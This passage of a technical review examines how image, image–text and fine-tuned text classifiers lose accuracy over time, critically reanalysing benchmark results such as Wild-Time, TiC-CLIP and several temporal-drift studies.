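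The average horizon may also be too low, because Iovine and colleagues tested each model only up to six years ahead. The ten horizons were 4, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6 years. The four models with six-year horizons were still above the tolerance when the test ended, so their true horizons may be longer. It would be clearer to report that six models fell below the tolerance after four or five years and that four had not done so by the sixth.

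The formula has a further problem. It finds the last gap at which the ratio is acceptable, but Iovine and colleagues describe the horizon as the time before performance drops below the tolerance. The two differ when a score falls below the tolerance and later recovers to it. If a model's ratios over three years are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.92 and the tolerance is 0.9, the formula gives three years, even though the model was below the tolerance in the second. For a decision about retraining, stopping at the first failure is safer, and gives one year. Yearbook scores recover in some later years, so this can happen in practice.

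Iovine and colleagues also define a Drift Horizon, which marks when a model's score has moved away from its own starting level.

### The *Wild-Time* scores

Yao and colleagues compare in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores on six tasks, using standard training and one split date per task. The readmission task is to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 15 days.

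| Task | Measure | ID | OOD | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | Accuracy | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 18.9% |
| Satellite images | Accuracy | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 | 6.9% |
| Hospital readmission | Accuracy | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 16.0% |
| Death in hospital | AUROC × 100 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 | 19.8% |
| News headlines | Accuracy | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 11.3% |
| arXiv titles | Accuracy | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 14.6% |
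| Average | | | | 11.5 | 14.6% |

The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the average across these scores is 11.5 points, or 14.6% if each drop is taken as a share of its ID score. Only two of the six tasks, the yearbook portraits and death in hospital, come close to 20%. The most likely explanation is that the abstract is out of date. Yao and colleagues had presented an earlier version at a workshop, with seven datasets and an average drop of 21%, and the 20% figure may be derived from that one. The scores themselves are a better source than the abstract for the typical size of temporal decay on the benchmark.

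The 14.6% figure averages results that aren't directly comparable. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 50, so a drop from 90.9 to 72.9 removes 44% of the model's advantage over chance, although the relative drop is only 19.8%. The same relative drop on the arXiv task would remove a much smaller share of that advantage, because random guesses among its 172 categories are rarely correct.

The choice of datasets raises the average drop. Yao and colleagues left out a precipitation task because its scores for the two periods, 46.08 and 47.56, showed no real drop. A drug-binding task is also absent from the final six. Including the precipitation task would lower the average from 11.5 points to about 10. Leaving out data without decay makes sense for a benchmark, because such data can't be used to test whether a training method reduces decay. Yao and colleagues also chose the split dates with the largest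 gaps, which raises the average further.

### The mixed-split control

To check whether the later data were simply harder, Yao and colleagues also trained models on a mixed split, which includes training data from before and after the split date. If such a model does well on later data, those data are learnable, and the original model's low score must be partly due to its age. If it does as badly as the original model, the difficulty of the later data is the better explanation.

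On five of the six tasks, the mixed split recovers most of the drop, which is the best evidence in *Wild-Time* that the drops it reports are mainly temporal decay. The exception is hospital readmission, where the mixed-split model scored 57.18%, below the 61.33% of the model that had seen no data from the test period. *Wild-Time* does not acknowledge this in its account of the control. The difference may be chance, since each result averages only three seeds, but on this task the control provides no evidence that the model's age caused the fall from 73.0% to 61.3%.

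The other five results are less trustworthy if the mixed-split models trained on any of their test examples. In Eval-Fix, the OOD test set contains every example from the later periods, and a mixed-split model has to train on some examples from those periods. If Yao and colleagues scored it on the full OOD test set, they tested it on some of its own training examples. If they held back part of each period for testing, there was no overlap, but the mixed-split and OOD scores come from different sets of examples. The instructions for their public code cover Eval-Fix and Eval-Stream but give no option for a mixed split, so readers can't tell from them which method was used. Overlap would raise the mixed-split scores and overstate how much of the drop came from age, but it could not explain the low score on readmission.

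The published counts for the yearbook task suggest a small overlap between training and test data in Eval-Fix itself. Yao and colleagues list 14,901 training portraits and 1,677 held-out ones. Together, these exceed their counts for 1930–1969 by 828, which fits their statement that the training period includes 1970. But the OOD total of 21,439 also includes every portrait from 1970. If the counts describe the data as used, about 745 of the OOD test portraits, or 3.5%, were in the training set, which would raise the OOD score by less than a point. The counts for the other tasks show no such overlap.

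Even when its training and test sets share no examples, a mixed split has the weaknesses of any random split, so its score is an upper reference that no model deployed at the time could have matched.

### Why two controls disagree about the yearbooks

Judged by the mixed split, most of the drop on the yearbook portraits is due to the model's age. Iovine and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite after testing a pipeline that learns image features without labels and feeds them to a classifier designed for streams of data. Around 1970, its accuracy was about 99% on the training year and 77% on later years, but its TAS was close to 90%, so they attribute the drop largely to harder portraits. The figures imply that the aligned models averaged about 86% on those later years (77/0.90). About 13 of the 22 points lost would then be due to harder portraits and 9 to the model's age.

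An important difference between the controls is how much data each reference model trains on. TAS defines the aligned model as one trained on the target year. The yearbook data contain 2,326 training portraits for 1970–1974, or about 465 a year, and fewer than 300 a year after 2010. The Eval-Fix model trains on 14,901 portraits, and a mixed-split model can also train on decades of portraits, many from years that resemble the test year. An aligned model with a few hundred examples may score poorly because it has too little training data, and its errors then add to the measured difficulty of the test data. In the invented matrix, suppose the year 3 model had trained on a tenth of the data and scored 79% on its own year instead of 85%. The year 1 model's fall of 14 points would then split into 11 for difficulty and 3 for age, although neither that model nor the test data had changed.

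This effect can be large on satellite images. In Yao and colleagues' test, standard training on all the images from the training period reached 58.1% accuracy. When Iovine and colleagues trained a separate model on each year, the models averaged 31.9% on their own years. Other training settings may explain some of the difference, but the pooled model scored 54.1% even on later images. Dividing its accuracy by that of single-year models tested on their own years would give a ratio well above 1, which the cut would reduce to 1, a perfect score.

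Differences in the amount of training data per year can also make ageing look worse than it is. The satellite data have 1,338 training images for 2007 and 21,404 for 2012. If a tester compares single-year models on images from 2012, the model trained on 2012 images has had about sixteen times as much training data as the 2007 model, so its lead is due to the amount of data as well as the date.

A shortage of data probably does not fully explain the yearbook results, however. Iovine and colleagues also applied standard training to each year's portraits separately. The lowest TAS for standard training was 73.1%, and its accuracy on later years never fell below 70.3%. The aligned models in that worst case must therefore have averaged at least 96% accuracy (70.3/0.731). Single-year models could thus learn those portraits well, and nearly all of the loss, about 26 points, came from the models'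 age. This agrees with the mixed split and suggests that much of the "difficulty" around 1970 was specific to the feature-learning pipeline.

Iovine and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that later portraits are harder to classify. In their two-dimensional map of image features, the male and female clusters overlap more with each decade. The strength of this evidence depends on which portraits were used to train the network that produced the features. If it had learned mainly from early portraits, it would separate later ones poorly because they are further in time from its training data, even if they were no harder to classify.

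A tester can avoid most of this ambiguity by changing only the dates of the training data. The tester replaces some of the old model's training examples with an equal number from the test period, keeps the test examples separate, and trains again. Because the training set stays the same size, any gain comes from having newer data rather than more of it. The tester can also train the retrained model on several sample sizes. If its score is still rising at the largest size, it has not reached the best score possible on the test data, and the estimate of that data's difficulty is too high.

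## How fast image models decay

On the yearbook portraits alone, the loss in accuracy ranges from about 3 percentage points to more than 18. With some training cutoffs, models score higher on later portraits than on those from the cutoff year. The size of the loss depends partly on the type of model, but more on the training cutoff.

### The yearbook portraits by test year

Yao and colleagues used a small convolutional network, a model that learns small patterns and recognises them anywhere in an image. When trained on data up to 1970, it averaged 79.5% accuracy on later portraits, with a low of 63.1% in the worst year. The decline wasn't steady, and the network did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. The average had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across three random seeds, so the score for any single year is uncertain.

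Some years seem to be hard for every model. The mixed-split model, which also trained on portraits from after 1970, averages 94.6% on the later years but only 78.6% in its worst one. Results from Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the late 1970s are among the hard years. Their largest convolutional network scores 97.1% on held-out portraits from 1944 after training on everything up to that year. After training up to 1978, on far more data, it scores only 85.9% on portraits from 1978 but 91.4% on the years that follow. Of their 21 models, 18 do better on the years after 1978 than on 1978. The hard years lower the later score when the cutoff is 1970, but they lower the ID score instead when it is 1978, so the decay seems to vanish.

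The loss is usually much smaller over short gaps. Iovine and colleagues trained a separate model on each year's portraits and tested it on the years that followed (the next ten, if they kept the *Wild-Time* setting). With standard training, the models averaged 94.7% accuracy on their training year and 91.8% on later years, a loss of 2.9 points. But the model from the worst training year averaged 70.3% on later years, so the average loss is a poor guide to how much a particular model will lose.

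### Do the most accurate networks decay fastest?

The broadest comparison of image models on these portraits comes from Holzinger and Colletti, who shrank the portraits to 32 by 32 pixels and tested 21 models. They trained twelve from scratch, in small, medium and large versions of four families:

- Multilayer perceptrons take the pixels as a plain list of numbers, with no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours.
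- Convolutional networks look for local patterns.
- Residual networks are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, which make deep networks easier to train.
- Vision transformers cut the image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other.

The other nine models are pretrained encoders, networks that had already learned general image features from large collections of pictures. Holzinger and Colletti kept these encoders frozen and trained only a simple classifier on top. For each of 104 years, they trained every model on all the portraits up to that year, with five seeds, and tested it on the portraits from every year.

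The table shows nine of the models. The ID score is the average over all cutoffs, and the later score is the average over every pair of a cutoff and a later test year. The last column divides the points lost by the model's lead over guessing, which scores 50% on this task.

| Model | Trained parameters | ID score (%) | Later years (%) | Points lost | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
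| Convolutional, large | 2.1 million | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Convolutional, medium | 542,000 | 92.3 | 78.4 | 13.9 | 33% |
| Residual, large | 2.1 million | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| Perceptron, large | 2.1 million | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35% |
| Perceptron, small | 98,000 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| Vision transformer, large | 2.2 million | 68.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 44% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 2,000 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
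| ViT-S16, frozen | 770 | 72.2 | 61.8 | 10.4 | 47% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 770 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that are most accurate within the training period decay fastest. This is true in percentage points, but not as a share of each model's initial lead over chance, which is 50%. The best convolutional networks lose about 14 points, the frozen encoders between 7.9 and 10.4, and the smallest perceptron 7.1. But a model that starts at 69% is only 19 points above chance, whereas one that starts at 93% is 43 points above it. As a share of that lead, the convolutional networks lose slightly less than the small perceptron and much less than most of the frozen encoders.

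A third way to measure decay is by the growth in errors. The large convolutional network's error rate almost triples, from 7.3% to 21.0%, while the small perceptron's rises by only about a quarter, from 30.6% to 37.7%. Whether accurate models decay faster therefore depends on whether decay is measured in percentage points, the lead over guessing or the growth in errors. For someone choosing a model, accuracy on later data matters more than any of these, and the large convolutional network has the highest of all 21 models. Choosing the small perceptron for its stability would mean accepting 62% accuracy on later portraits instead of 79%. For cutoffs of 1944, 1978 and 2012, the most accurate model on later data is also a convolutional or residual network.

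A more accurate model can lose more points even when the architecture stays the same. When Yao and colleagues retrained their convolutional network on a third of the usual training portraits, its ID accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.0% and its OOD accuracy from 79.5% to 77.1%, so the drop from ID to OOD shrank from 18.5 to 16.9 points. Both versions lost 38% of their accuracy above chance. This match is partly luck, because OOD scores vary so much between seeds, but it suggests that differences in starting accuracy may produce much of the pattern that Holzinger and Colletti attribute to architecture.

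The models with the earlier half of the cutoffs, which trained on fewer portraits, account for half of the table's ID scores but three-quarters of its later ones. Part of the measured decay is therefore due to their small training sets.

The ranking of model families by accuracy loss can change at a single cutoff. With a cutoff of 1944, frozen encoders lose the most, at 21.4 points on average, followed by vision transformers at 20.3, convolutional networks at 16.7, residual networks at 16.2 and perceptrons at 12.4. This contradicts the general conclusion that frozen encoders are steadier than convolutional networks. They seem steadier in the overall averages partly because many of the early models had barely learned the task and had little accuracy to lose.

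The comparison also depends on model size, since only the smallest perceptron loses unusually little accuracy. The medium and large ones lose 12.7 and 12.2 points, about as much as the smallest convolutional and residual networks, which lose 12.3 each. Among the medium-sized models, the perceptron loses just 0.4 points less than the residual network. Among the three vision transformers, by contrast, the large one loses the least, but it is also the least accurate. Across all 21 models, those with an ID score below 80% lose at most 10.4 points, and those above 80% lose at least 12.2.

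The frozen encoders are a poor test of pretraining in general. Holzinger and Colletti trained only 770 to about 4,000 parameters for each, on very small images. A fine-tuned encoder might be more accurate, and time might affect it differently. The encoders had also learned from modern pictures, so, like the text classifiers built on RoBERTa, they were not limited to their nominal cutoffs.

Holzinger and Colletti use saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a model's output, as evidence for why convolutional networks decay. When the cutoff moves from 1950 to 1970, the convolutional network's map changes from a scatter over the cheeks and mouth to two bright spots at the eyes. The perceptron's map covers the whole frame at both cutoffs. The maps show that the convolutional network comes to rely on finer detail, but not that this detail stops being informative later. A more direct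 test would be to cover the eyes in portraits from different decades and measure the change in accuracy.

### Satellite images

Decay is smaller on the *Wild-Time* satellite task, in which the model identifies how people use a building or piece of land. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy fell from 58.1% to 54.1%. The standard deviation across random seeds was 0.25 points or less, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

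Accuracy in the worst year is much lower, at 46.0%. If the test period runs from 2013 to 2017, as the image counts suggest, the other four years average 56.1%, only two points below the ID score. The worst year is probably 2017, the furthest from the training data, because accuracy was higher in closer years. A model with an average drop of four points could therefore have stayed almost as accurate as it was at first for several years, then become much worse. The scores alone don't show whether 2017 was harder for every model.

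As with the portraits, a model with a smaller drop can still be less accurate on later images. A model trained on a third of the images lost only 1.1 points, falling from 51.7% to 50.6%, but the model trained on all of them was 3.4 points more accurate on later images. Stronger networks were also more accurate on later images. ResNet18, a small residual network, reached 47.9%, compared with 52.9% for the larger ResNet50 and 54.1% for the standard network.

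Models trained on a single year seem to lose accuracy faster. When Iovine and colleagues trained a separate model on each year's satellite images, accuracy averaged 31.9% on the training year and 25.7% on later years, a relative loss of 19%, compared with 7% for the model trained on many years. Training on more years probably exposes a model to more of the variation found in later images, but it also provides many more images, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

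Location matters more than date on this task. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), the benchmark from which Yao and colleagues took the images, treats the task as a shift in both time and place. The test images come from later years than the training images, and the main score is the accuracy in the worst-scoring region. The paper's example model correctly classifies 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. This gap of 22.5 points is more than five times the average drop over time.

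As in the lending example, a changing mix of cases could therefore look like decay. If Africa's share of the images rose by 18 percentage points and the Americas' share fell by the same amount, overall accuracy would fall by about four points, as large a drop as Yao and colleagues measured. A tester can rule this out by scoring each region separately or by giving the regions the same weights every year.

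Accuracy may also decay faster in some regions than in others. New building changes some places faster, and a model trained on few images from a region may be less accurate when that region changes. The two figures from Koh and colleagues can't show whether accuracy decays faster in Africa, because both describe later test images. That would require scores for each region before and after the cutoff.

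### Image–text models trained on web data

Researchers first built large dated image collections mainly to study continual learning, in which a model updates as new data arrive. Two examples from 2021 are CLOC, with 39 million images from 2006 to 2014, and CLEAR, with 7.8 million from 2004 to 2014. Both are classification benchmarks without captions.

Models such as CLIP depend on captions. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with text from before the end of 2020. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and training makes the numbers for an image similar to those for its caption. A user can then search for pictures by description, or classify a picture by comparing it with the names of possible categories, without training the model on that task.

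To measure how such models lose accuracy over time, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (*TiC-CLIP*, 2023) added dates to 12.7 billion image–text pairs from Common Crawl, covering 2014 to 2022. For each period, they drew samples of 4,000 pairs and tested whether a model could match each image to its caption and each caption to its image. They compared OpenAI's models with newer ones from OpenCLIP, a public collection of models trained on data up to 2022.

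OpenAI's models scored about 8% lower than the newer models on pairs from 2021–2022. OpenAI's models did worse on these pairs than on pairs from 2014–2016, while the newer models did about as well on both. The newer models serve as a rough aligned reference, and their steady scores make it unlikely that the recent pairs were simply harder.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the newer models were trained on Common Crawl, which is also the source of the test pairs. Garg and colleagues retrained some of them without any of the test pairs and found the same trends, so the models had not just memorised the answers. The newer models may still have been more familiar with that kind of web page, but this should have helped them on the older pairs as well as the recent ones. A smaller weakness is that each pair is dated by its first appearance in a crawl, which probably makes the measured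 decay too small.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem. OpenAI's models were slightly more robust than the newer ones on variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object. The images in these tests don't change as a model ages, so a team relying on them would have seen no sign of ageing.

The decay was also concentrated in certain subjects. The gap between old and new models was much wider for captions that mention COVID-19 and small for pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. When Garg and colleagues collected dated web images of ImageNet's own categories, the gap was only about 1% overall. It was larger for motor vehicles, although the paper reports it as 4% in the main text and 7% in an appendix. Even a familiar category can change meaning, as "mask" did when surgical masks replaced masquerade masks in the pictures. Fewer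 objects were also photographed against plain white backgrounds.

Garg and colleagues also trained their own models from scratch at successive dates, each on all the data available by then. The table gives the average accuracy for the classification tasks and, for matching, the average share of cases in which the correct partner ranks first.

| Task and source | Same period as cutoff | Later periods | Difference | Earlier periods |
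|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, web images | 58.6 | 41.8 | 16.8 | 64.3 |
| Matching, Flickr images | 61.8 | 26.9 | 34.9 | 66.1 |
| Matching, Reddit images | 43.1 | 33.4 | 9.7 | 48.5 |
| Classification, all ImageNet categories | 40.0 | 35.2 | 4.8 | 43.8 |
| Classification, motor vehicles | 56.8 | 50.7 | 6.1 | 62.6 |

These differences overstate the effect of the time gap. As in the yearbook comparison, the models with early cutoffs contribute most to the averages for later periods, and they had less data and computing power than the later models. Still, performance fell much more on matching than on classification of the same web images, which fits the finding that ImageNet's categories age slowly.

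The 35-point loss on Flickr is surprising, because OpenAI's CLIP had kept up well on Flickr pictures. One possible reason is that photographers often upload many pictures of the same event with similar captions. A random held-out pair would then closely resemble pairs in the training data, while a pair from a later year would not. The Flickr models also trained on only about 15 million pairs, a small fraction of what OpenAI used, so they may have learned less that carries over to new pictures.

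A model with a recent training cutoff may still have been trained mostly on older data. Developers often filter web data with an existing CLIP model and keep the image-text pairs it scores as good matches. Garg and colleagues found that this favours older pairs. They report that filtered data gave better results on standard tests but results over 5% worse on dated matching. But among their models updated year by year, the one trained on filtered data did better on later periods, scoring 57.1 against 47.6 for the one trained on less strictly filtered data. These results conflict unless the two comparisons used different test pairs, so the filter's effect on decay remains unclear.

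CLIP and its first successors are now old models, and some newer work on image–text models and time studies how well they date pictures rather than how their accuracy decays. *A Matter of Time* (2025) tests how accurately 37 models can date pictures, and *Seeing Time* (2026) examines whether six models infer dates from misleading visual shortcuts. In *A Matter of Time*, models trained on OpenAI's data were among the best at dating pictures, while those trained on CommonPool, the web collection that Garg and colleagues dated, did poorly. These results don't measure decay, because a model may recognise that a car dates from the 1950s and still misidentify a car from last year. A decay test would need scores on the same task for images from before and after each model's training cutoff.

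## How fast fine-tuned text models decay

Luu and colleagues found that text classifiers fine-tuned from the same language model can, after five years, be as accurate as classifiers trained on current text or no better than chance. The rate of decay must therefore depend heavily on the task and its data.

### Eight tasks with one language model

Luu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 language model on eight tasks drawn from tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. They trained each model on data from one of several periods, using a similar amount of data for each, and compared models trained on different periods on the same test data. Each score is an average over five random seeds. GPT-2 is small and old by current standards, so these results are a historical baseline.

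The table covers six of the tasks. The yearly loss is the temporal degradation score, measured in F1 points or, for summaries, in points of word overlap with a reference summary. The correlation measures how closely the losses follow a straight line. The last two columns show how many points a misaligned model scores below the aligned one.

| Task | Earliest and latest periods | Yearly loss | Correlation | Earliest model on latest data | Latest model on earliest data |
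|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician, from a tweet | 2015, 2020 | 7.72 | 0.98 | 29.6 | 45.6 |
| Publisher of a news article | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 5.46 | 0.85 | 35.8 | 22.8 |
| Summary of a news article | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 1.38 | 0.91 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Framing of a news article | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 2014, 2019 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
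| Star rating of a Yelp review | 2014, 2019 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The two science tasks cover longer spans. One is to label technical terms in abstracts by type, such as "method" or "material". A model trained on abstracts from 1980–1999 scored 15.3 points lower than the aligned model on abstracts from 2010–2016. The other task is to classify papers by whether they appeared at AAAI, a general AI conference, or ICML, a machine-learning conference. The oldest model scored 13.0 points lower than the aligned model on this task after nine years.

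Models also do worse on text older than their training data. The party classifier trained on 2020 tweets scores 45.8 on tweets from 2015, compared with 91.4 for the model trained on 2015 tweets. The yearly loss averages results on older and newer text, which is why it is so much larger for the party task than for the others. On newer text alone, the party and publisher classifiers both lose about six points a year.

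### A party classifier that falls to chance

The party classifier trained on 2015 tweets scores 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. The second score is no better than a coin toss, which would get about 49. A model trained on 2020 tweets scores 78.0 on the 2020 tweets, so about 13 of the 43 points lost come from the 2020 tweets being harder to classify and about 30 from the older model's age.

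The reversal of the party balance in the data is one cause of the fall, but probably not the main one. A model that has learned the 2015 ratio of about two Republicans to one Democrat overstates the odds of a Republican author about fourfold in 2020. This error changes the model's answer only when the wording is less than twice as likely from one party as from the other. If a tweet's wording is five times as likely from a Democrat, the old model puts the odds of a Democratic author at 5 to 2 instead of the correct 10 to 1, but its answer is still "Democrat".

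For a model to score 91.4 in 2015, the wording of most tweets must have been enough to identify the author's party. For its score to fall to chance, the wording that separated the parties must have changed too. The 2020 model may also have an advantage that has little to do with the date, because it can learn to recognise individual authors if the same politicians' tweets appear in both its training and test data.

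Other tasks also suggest that changes in label balance are not the main cause of fast decay. Luu and colleagues found marked label drift in news framing, but performance on that task fell by only about a point a year. For the publisher task, they kept Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* equally common in every period, and the oldest model still trailed by 35.8 points.

Models lost accuracy much more slowly on a similar political task. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) trained models to identify which of five political Reddit forums a comment came from. Their data covered 36 months from March 2017, with a fifth of each month's comments from each forum. They fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT, a forerunner of RoBERTa, on 20,000 comments from each month and compared these models with a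 control fine-tuned on the same number of comments spread over all 36 months.

On comments from December 2019, the model from April 2017 scored 8.3% below the control, and the model from December 2019 scored 3.0% above it. This gap of roughly five F1 points after 32 months is about a fifth of the newer model's lead over guessing. The party classifier lost its entire lead over guessing in five years.

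Röttger and Pierrehumbert also report that their models generally did better on past comments than on future ones. But they print results for only every fourth month, and in 22 of the 36 pairs of those months, the older model did better on the newer comments than the newer model did on the older ones. Their significance test covers all the months, so the printed ones may be unrepresentative, but it is unclear whether models for this task lose accuracy faster on past or future comments.

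### What makes a text task age

Changing vocabulary is an obvious possible cause of the decay. Luu and colleagues compared the 10,000 most frequent words of each period and found that models did better when the training and test periods shared more of them. The correlation was 0.84 for the party task and only 0.14 for Yelp ratings, where the vocabulary hardly changed. However, shared vocabulary and accuracy both fall as the time gap grows, so they would correlate even if something else caused the decay.

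On tweets, the party classifier loses 7.72 points a year, while the name classifier loses 0.96. Vocabulary alone also can't explain this difference. The rate of loss probably depends on whether the words that change are the ones the task relies on. In a tweet that mentions "My twin sister, Finola", the neighbouring words show that Finola is a person, even if the name never appeared in the model's training data.

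The Reddit comments support this explanation. Röttger and Pierrehumbert found that models further pretrained on recent news comments became much better at predicting names in the news, such as Brett Kavanaugh's in the month of his confirmation to the US Supreme Court. This did not help them tell the forums apart, because all five forums were discussing Kavanaugh. About two-thirds of the name fragments these models learned best appeared in more than one forum in the same month. The rest appeared in an average of 1.28 comments each, too few to affect the score.

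The forum classifiers did lose accuracy over time, so some useful cues must have changed. One may be how each forum talks about the same event. After President Trump dismissed Rex Tillerson as secretary of state in March 2018, a user of one forum expressed sympathy for Tillerson and a user of another insulted him. In such cases a classifier can identify the forum by the attitude, but it has to learn each forum's attitude again for each new person in the news.

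Changes in meaning are the hardest cause of decay to measure. They do occur, as when the arXiv phrase "neural network attack" moved from computer security towards machine learning. But Luu and colleagues did not try to separate them from other causes, so their results can't show how much of the decay such changes cause.

### News headlines and arXiv papers

Yao and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to assign HuffPost headlines to 11 news categories and arXiv titles to 172 subject categories. With training data up to 2015, accuracy on headlines fell from 79.4% to 70.4%. With training data up to 2016, accuracy on arXiv titles fell by about eight points. The mixed-split models recovered at least about four-fifths of each drop, although they may have been trained on some of their test examples.

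Most of the loss on headlines came early. Among the years after the training period, accuracy was highest in the first and fell as low as 68.7%. Those years averaged 70.4%, so the first can't have scored above 73.8%, and at least 5.5 of the nine points were lost by then. The Reddit classifiers also lost accuracy early. On average, they scored 5.1% above the control on comments from the month they were trained on, but only 1.1% above it on comments from the next month.

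A likely reason is that a randomly held-out test set contains texts about the same events as the training data. A headline from March 2015 may have several similar headlines in the training set, but a headline about a new story in 2016 has none. Even frequent retraining cannot remove this part of the loss, because a deployed model always works on text newer than its training data. A constant yearly rate would understate the loss in the first months and may overstate it later.

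Yao and colleagues probably also missed some decay because they kept only the 11 of 41 news categories that appeared in every year. A classifier on a live news site would receive articles in new categories, which it could never label correctly.

The label set matters a lot for results on arXiv papers. Holzinger and Colletti classified papers into seven categories instead of 172, using abstracts as well as titles. Most of their models lost between 2.7 and 3.4 AUROC points, from in-distribution scores of 97 to 98. Two frozen language models, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, were among those that did worse, losing 6.5 and 7.3 points.

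The seven categories include three areas of computer science and several distant branches of physics, so even an outdated model is unlikely to mistake a paper on general relativity for one on computer vision. With 172 categories, many errors are between closely related categories, whose boundaries are the most likely to move. In a hypothetical example, a classifier puts 54 of 100 papers in the right category, 30 in the wrong category of the right field, and 16 in the wrong field. A few years later the counts are 46, 37 and 17. Accuracy has fallen by eight points when measured by category, but by only one point when measured by field.

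Holzinger and Colletti also let a paper belong to several categories, so the model is not necessarily marked wrong on a paper that falls between two areas. AUROC makes a loss near the top of the scale look small. One of their models fell from 97.6 to 94.9, which means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs more than doubled, from 2.4% to 5.1%. The underlying language model's pretraining data also contained much of the later vocabulary. So the smaller loss is not evidence that arXiv classifiers have become more robust since 2022.

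### Product reviews

Models fine-tuned on reviews seem to lose accuracy slowly, but the size of the loss depends on how much weight the metric gives to unhappy customers. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict the star rating of Amazon reviews, using a million reviews from 2000 to 2013. The model predicted the rating correctly for about 76.0% of reviews from 2014 to 2018. A model trained on reviews from those later years was at most 1.1 percentage points more accurate in any year. On Yelp reviews, the largest difference was 3.1 points.

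Most Amazon reviews are positive, so a model can keep a high accuracy while getting worse at recognising complaints. Holzinger and Colletti therefore averaged the squared error separately for each star rating and gave the five ratings equal weight. They trained on reviews from 2014 onwards and tested up to 2023. The model that decayed fastest was a recurrent network, which reads text word by word. Its average squared error rose by 18%, from 0.696 to 0.824, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.91 stars instead of 0.83.

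As with the yearbook portraits, the model whose error rose least did not have the lowest later error. DeBERTa-v3's error rose least, by 0.043, but its later error of 0.849 was higher than the recurrent network's. A small transformer had the lowest later error, 0.776, after a rise of 0.090.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit their training period most closely end up among the least accurate. For recurrent networks, this holds at the earliest cutoff, when they had only half a year of reviews to learn from. But at the 2017 and 2020 cutoffs, the recurrent networks were still more accurate on later reviews than simple networks that ignore word order. A shortage of training data therefore explains the early result better than a general weakness in models that closely fit their training period.

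### Models that improve with age

In some tests an ageing model scores higher every few years. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, studied four tasks:

- finding names in tweets from 2014 to 2019;
- restoring capital letters in *New York Times* sentences from 1987 to 2004;
- recognising negative Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2018;
- assigning *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2004 to sections such as sports or business.

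Each model was trained on a single period of fixed size and tested only on later ones. The table gives F1 scores for models built on RoBERTa and models with no pretraining. The arrows run from the oldest model's score in the first period after its training data to its score in the last period. The newest model was trained on the second-to-last period.

| Task | RoBERTa, oldest model | RoBERTa, newest model, last period | No pretraining, oldest model | No pretraining, newest model, last period |
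|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 67.5 → 77.8 | 80.0 | 21.8 → 10.1 | 23.9 |
| Capital letters | 97.5 → 94.4 | 95.6 | 89.0 → 86.0 | 88.2 |
| Negative reviews | 69.9 → 73.9 | 78.9 | 41.6 → 37.7 | 59.7 |
| Newspaper sections | 84.2 → 78.2 | 86.6 | 59.7 → 48.0 | 68.6 |

Agarwal and Nenkova conclude that pretrained models do not necessarily deteriorate with time. This is correct if deterioration means a falling score, but older models can still do worse than newer ones on the same data. On the last period's reviews, the oldest RoBERTa model scores four points higher than it did at first, but five points lower than the newest model. The later reviews were evidently easier to classify. The 2019 tweets also seem to have been easier than the 2018 tweets, since the four RoBERTa models with scores for both years did about 10 points better on them.

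Their design also cannot measure any loss that occurs immediately after the training period. They had too few labelled tweets to hold out a test set from that period, so each model's first score comes from later data. If text classifiers often lose the most accuracy in the first step, as the HuffPost headlines suggest, these starting scores are already too low.

The more robust finding is that pretraining reduces the loss of accuracy. Without pretraining, the model trained on the oldest reviews scores 22.0 points lower on the last period's reviews than the model trained on the newest. With RoBERTa, the gap is 5.0 points. For newspaper sections, it shrinks from 20.6 points to 8.4. Much of the earlier research on ageing text models used methods without pretraining, so the decay rates it reports are probably too high for current classifiers.

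Part of this benefit may come from RoBERTa's pretraining on text from the test years. Agarwal and Nenkova think this unlikely, because models built on GloVe, a set of word vectors released in 2014, still improved their average score on Amazon reviews from 2016 to 2018. But on those reviews the GloVe model trained on the oldest labels scored 42.8, while the one trained on the newest scored 64.7. This large gap could arise because GloVe had no pretraining on text from the test years or because it is a much weaker starting point than RoBERTa, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

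### Content moderation

Classifiers of abusive posts lose accuracy over time for reasons that don't apply to classifiers of news sections. People change their wording to get past a filter, as Agarwal and Nenkova note of spam. Standards for what counts as abuse also change. Luu and colleagues warn that labels can be anachronistic if annotators judge texts from another period, which may matter for subjects such as social norms. Decay rates measured on news or reviews are therefore probably too low for moderation.

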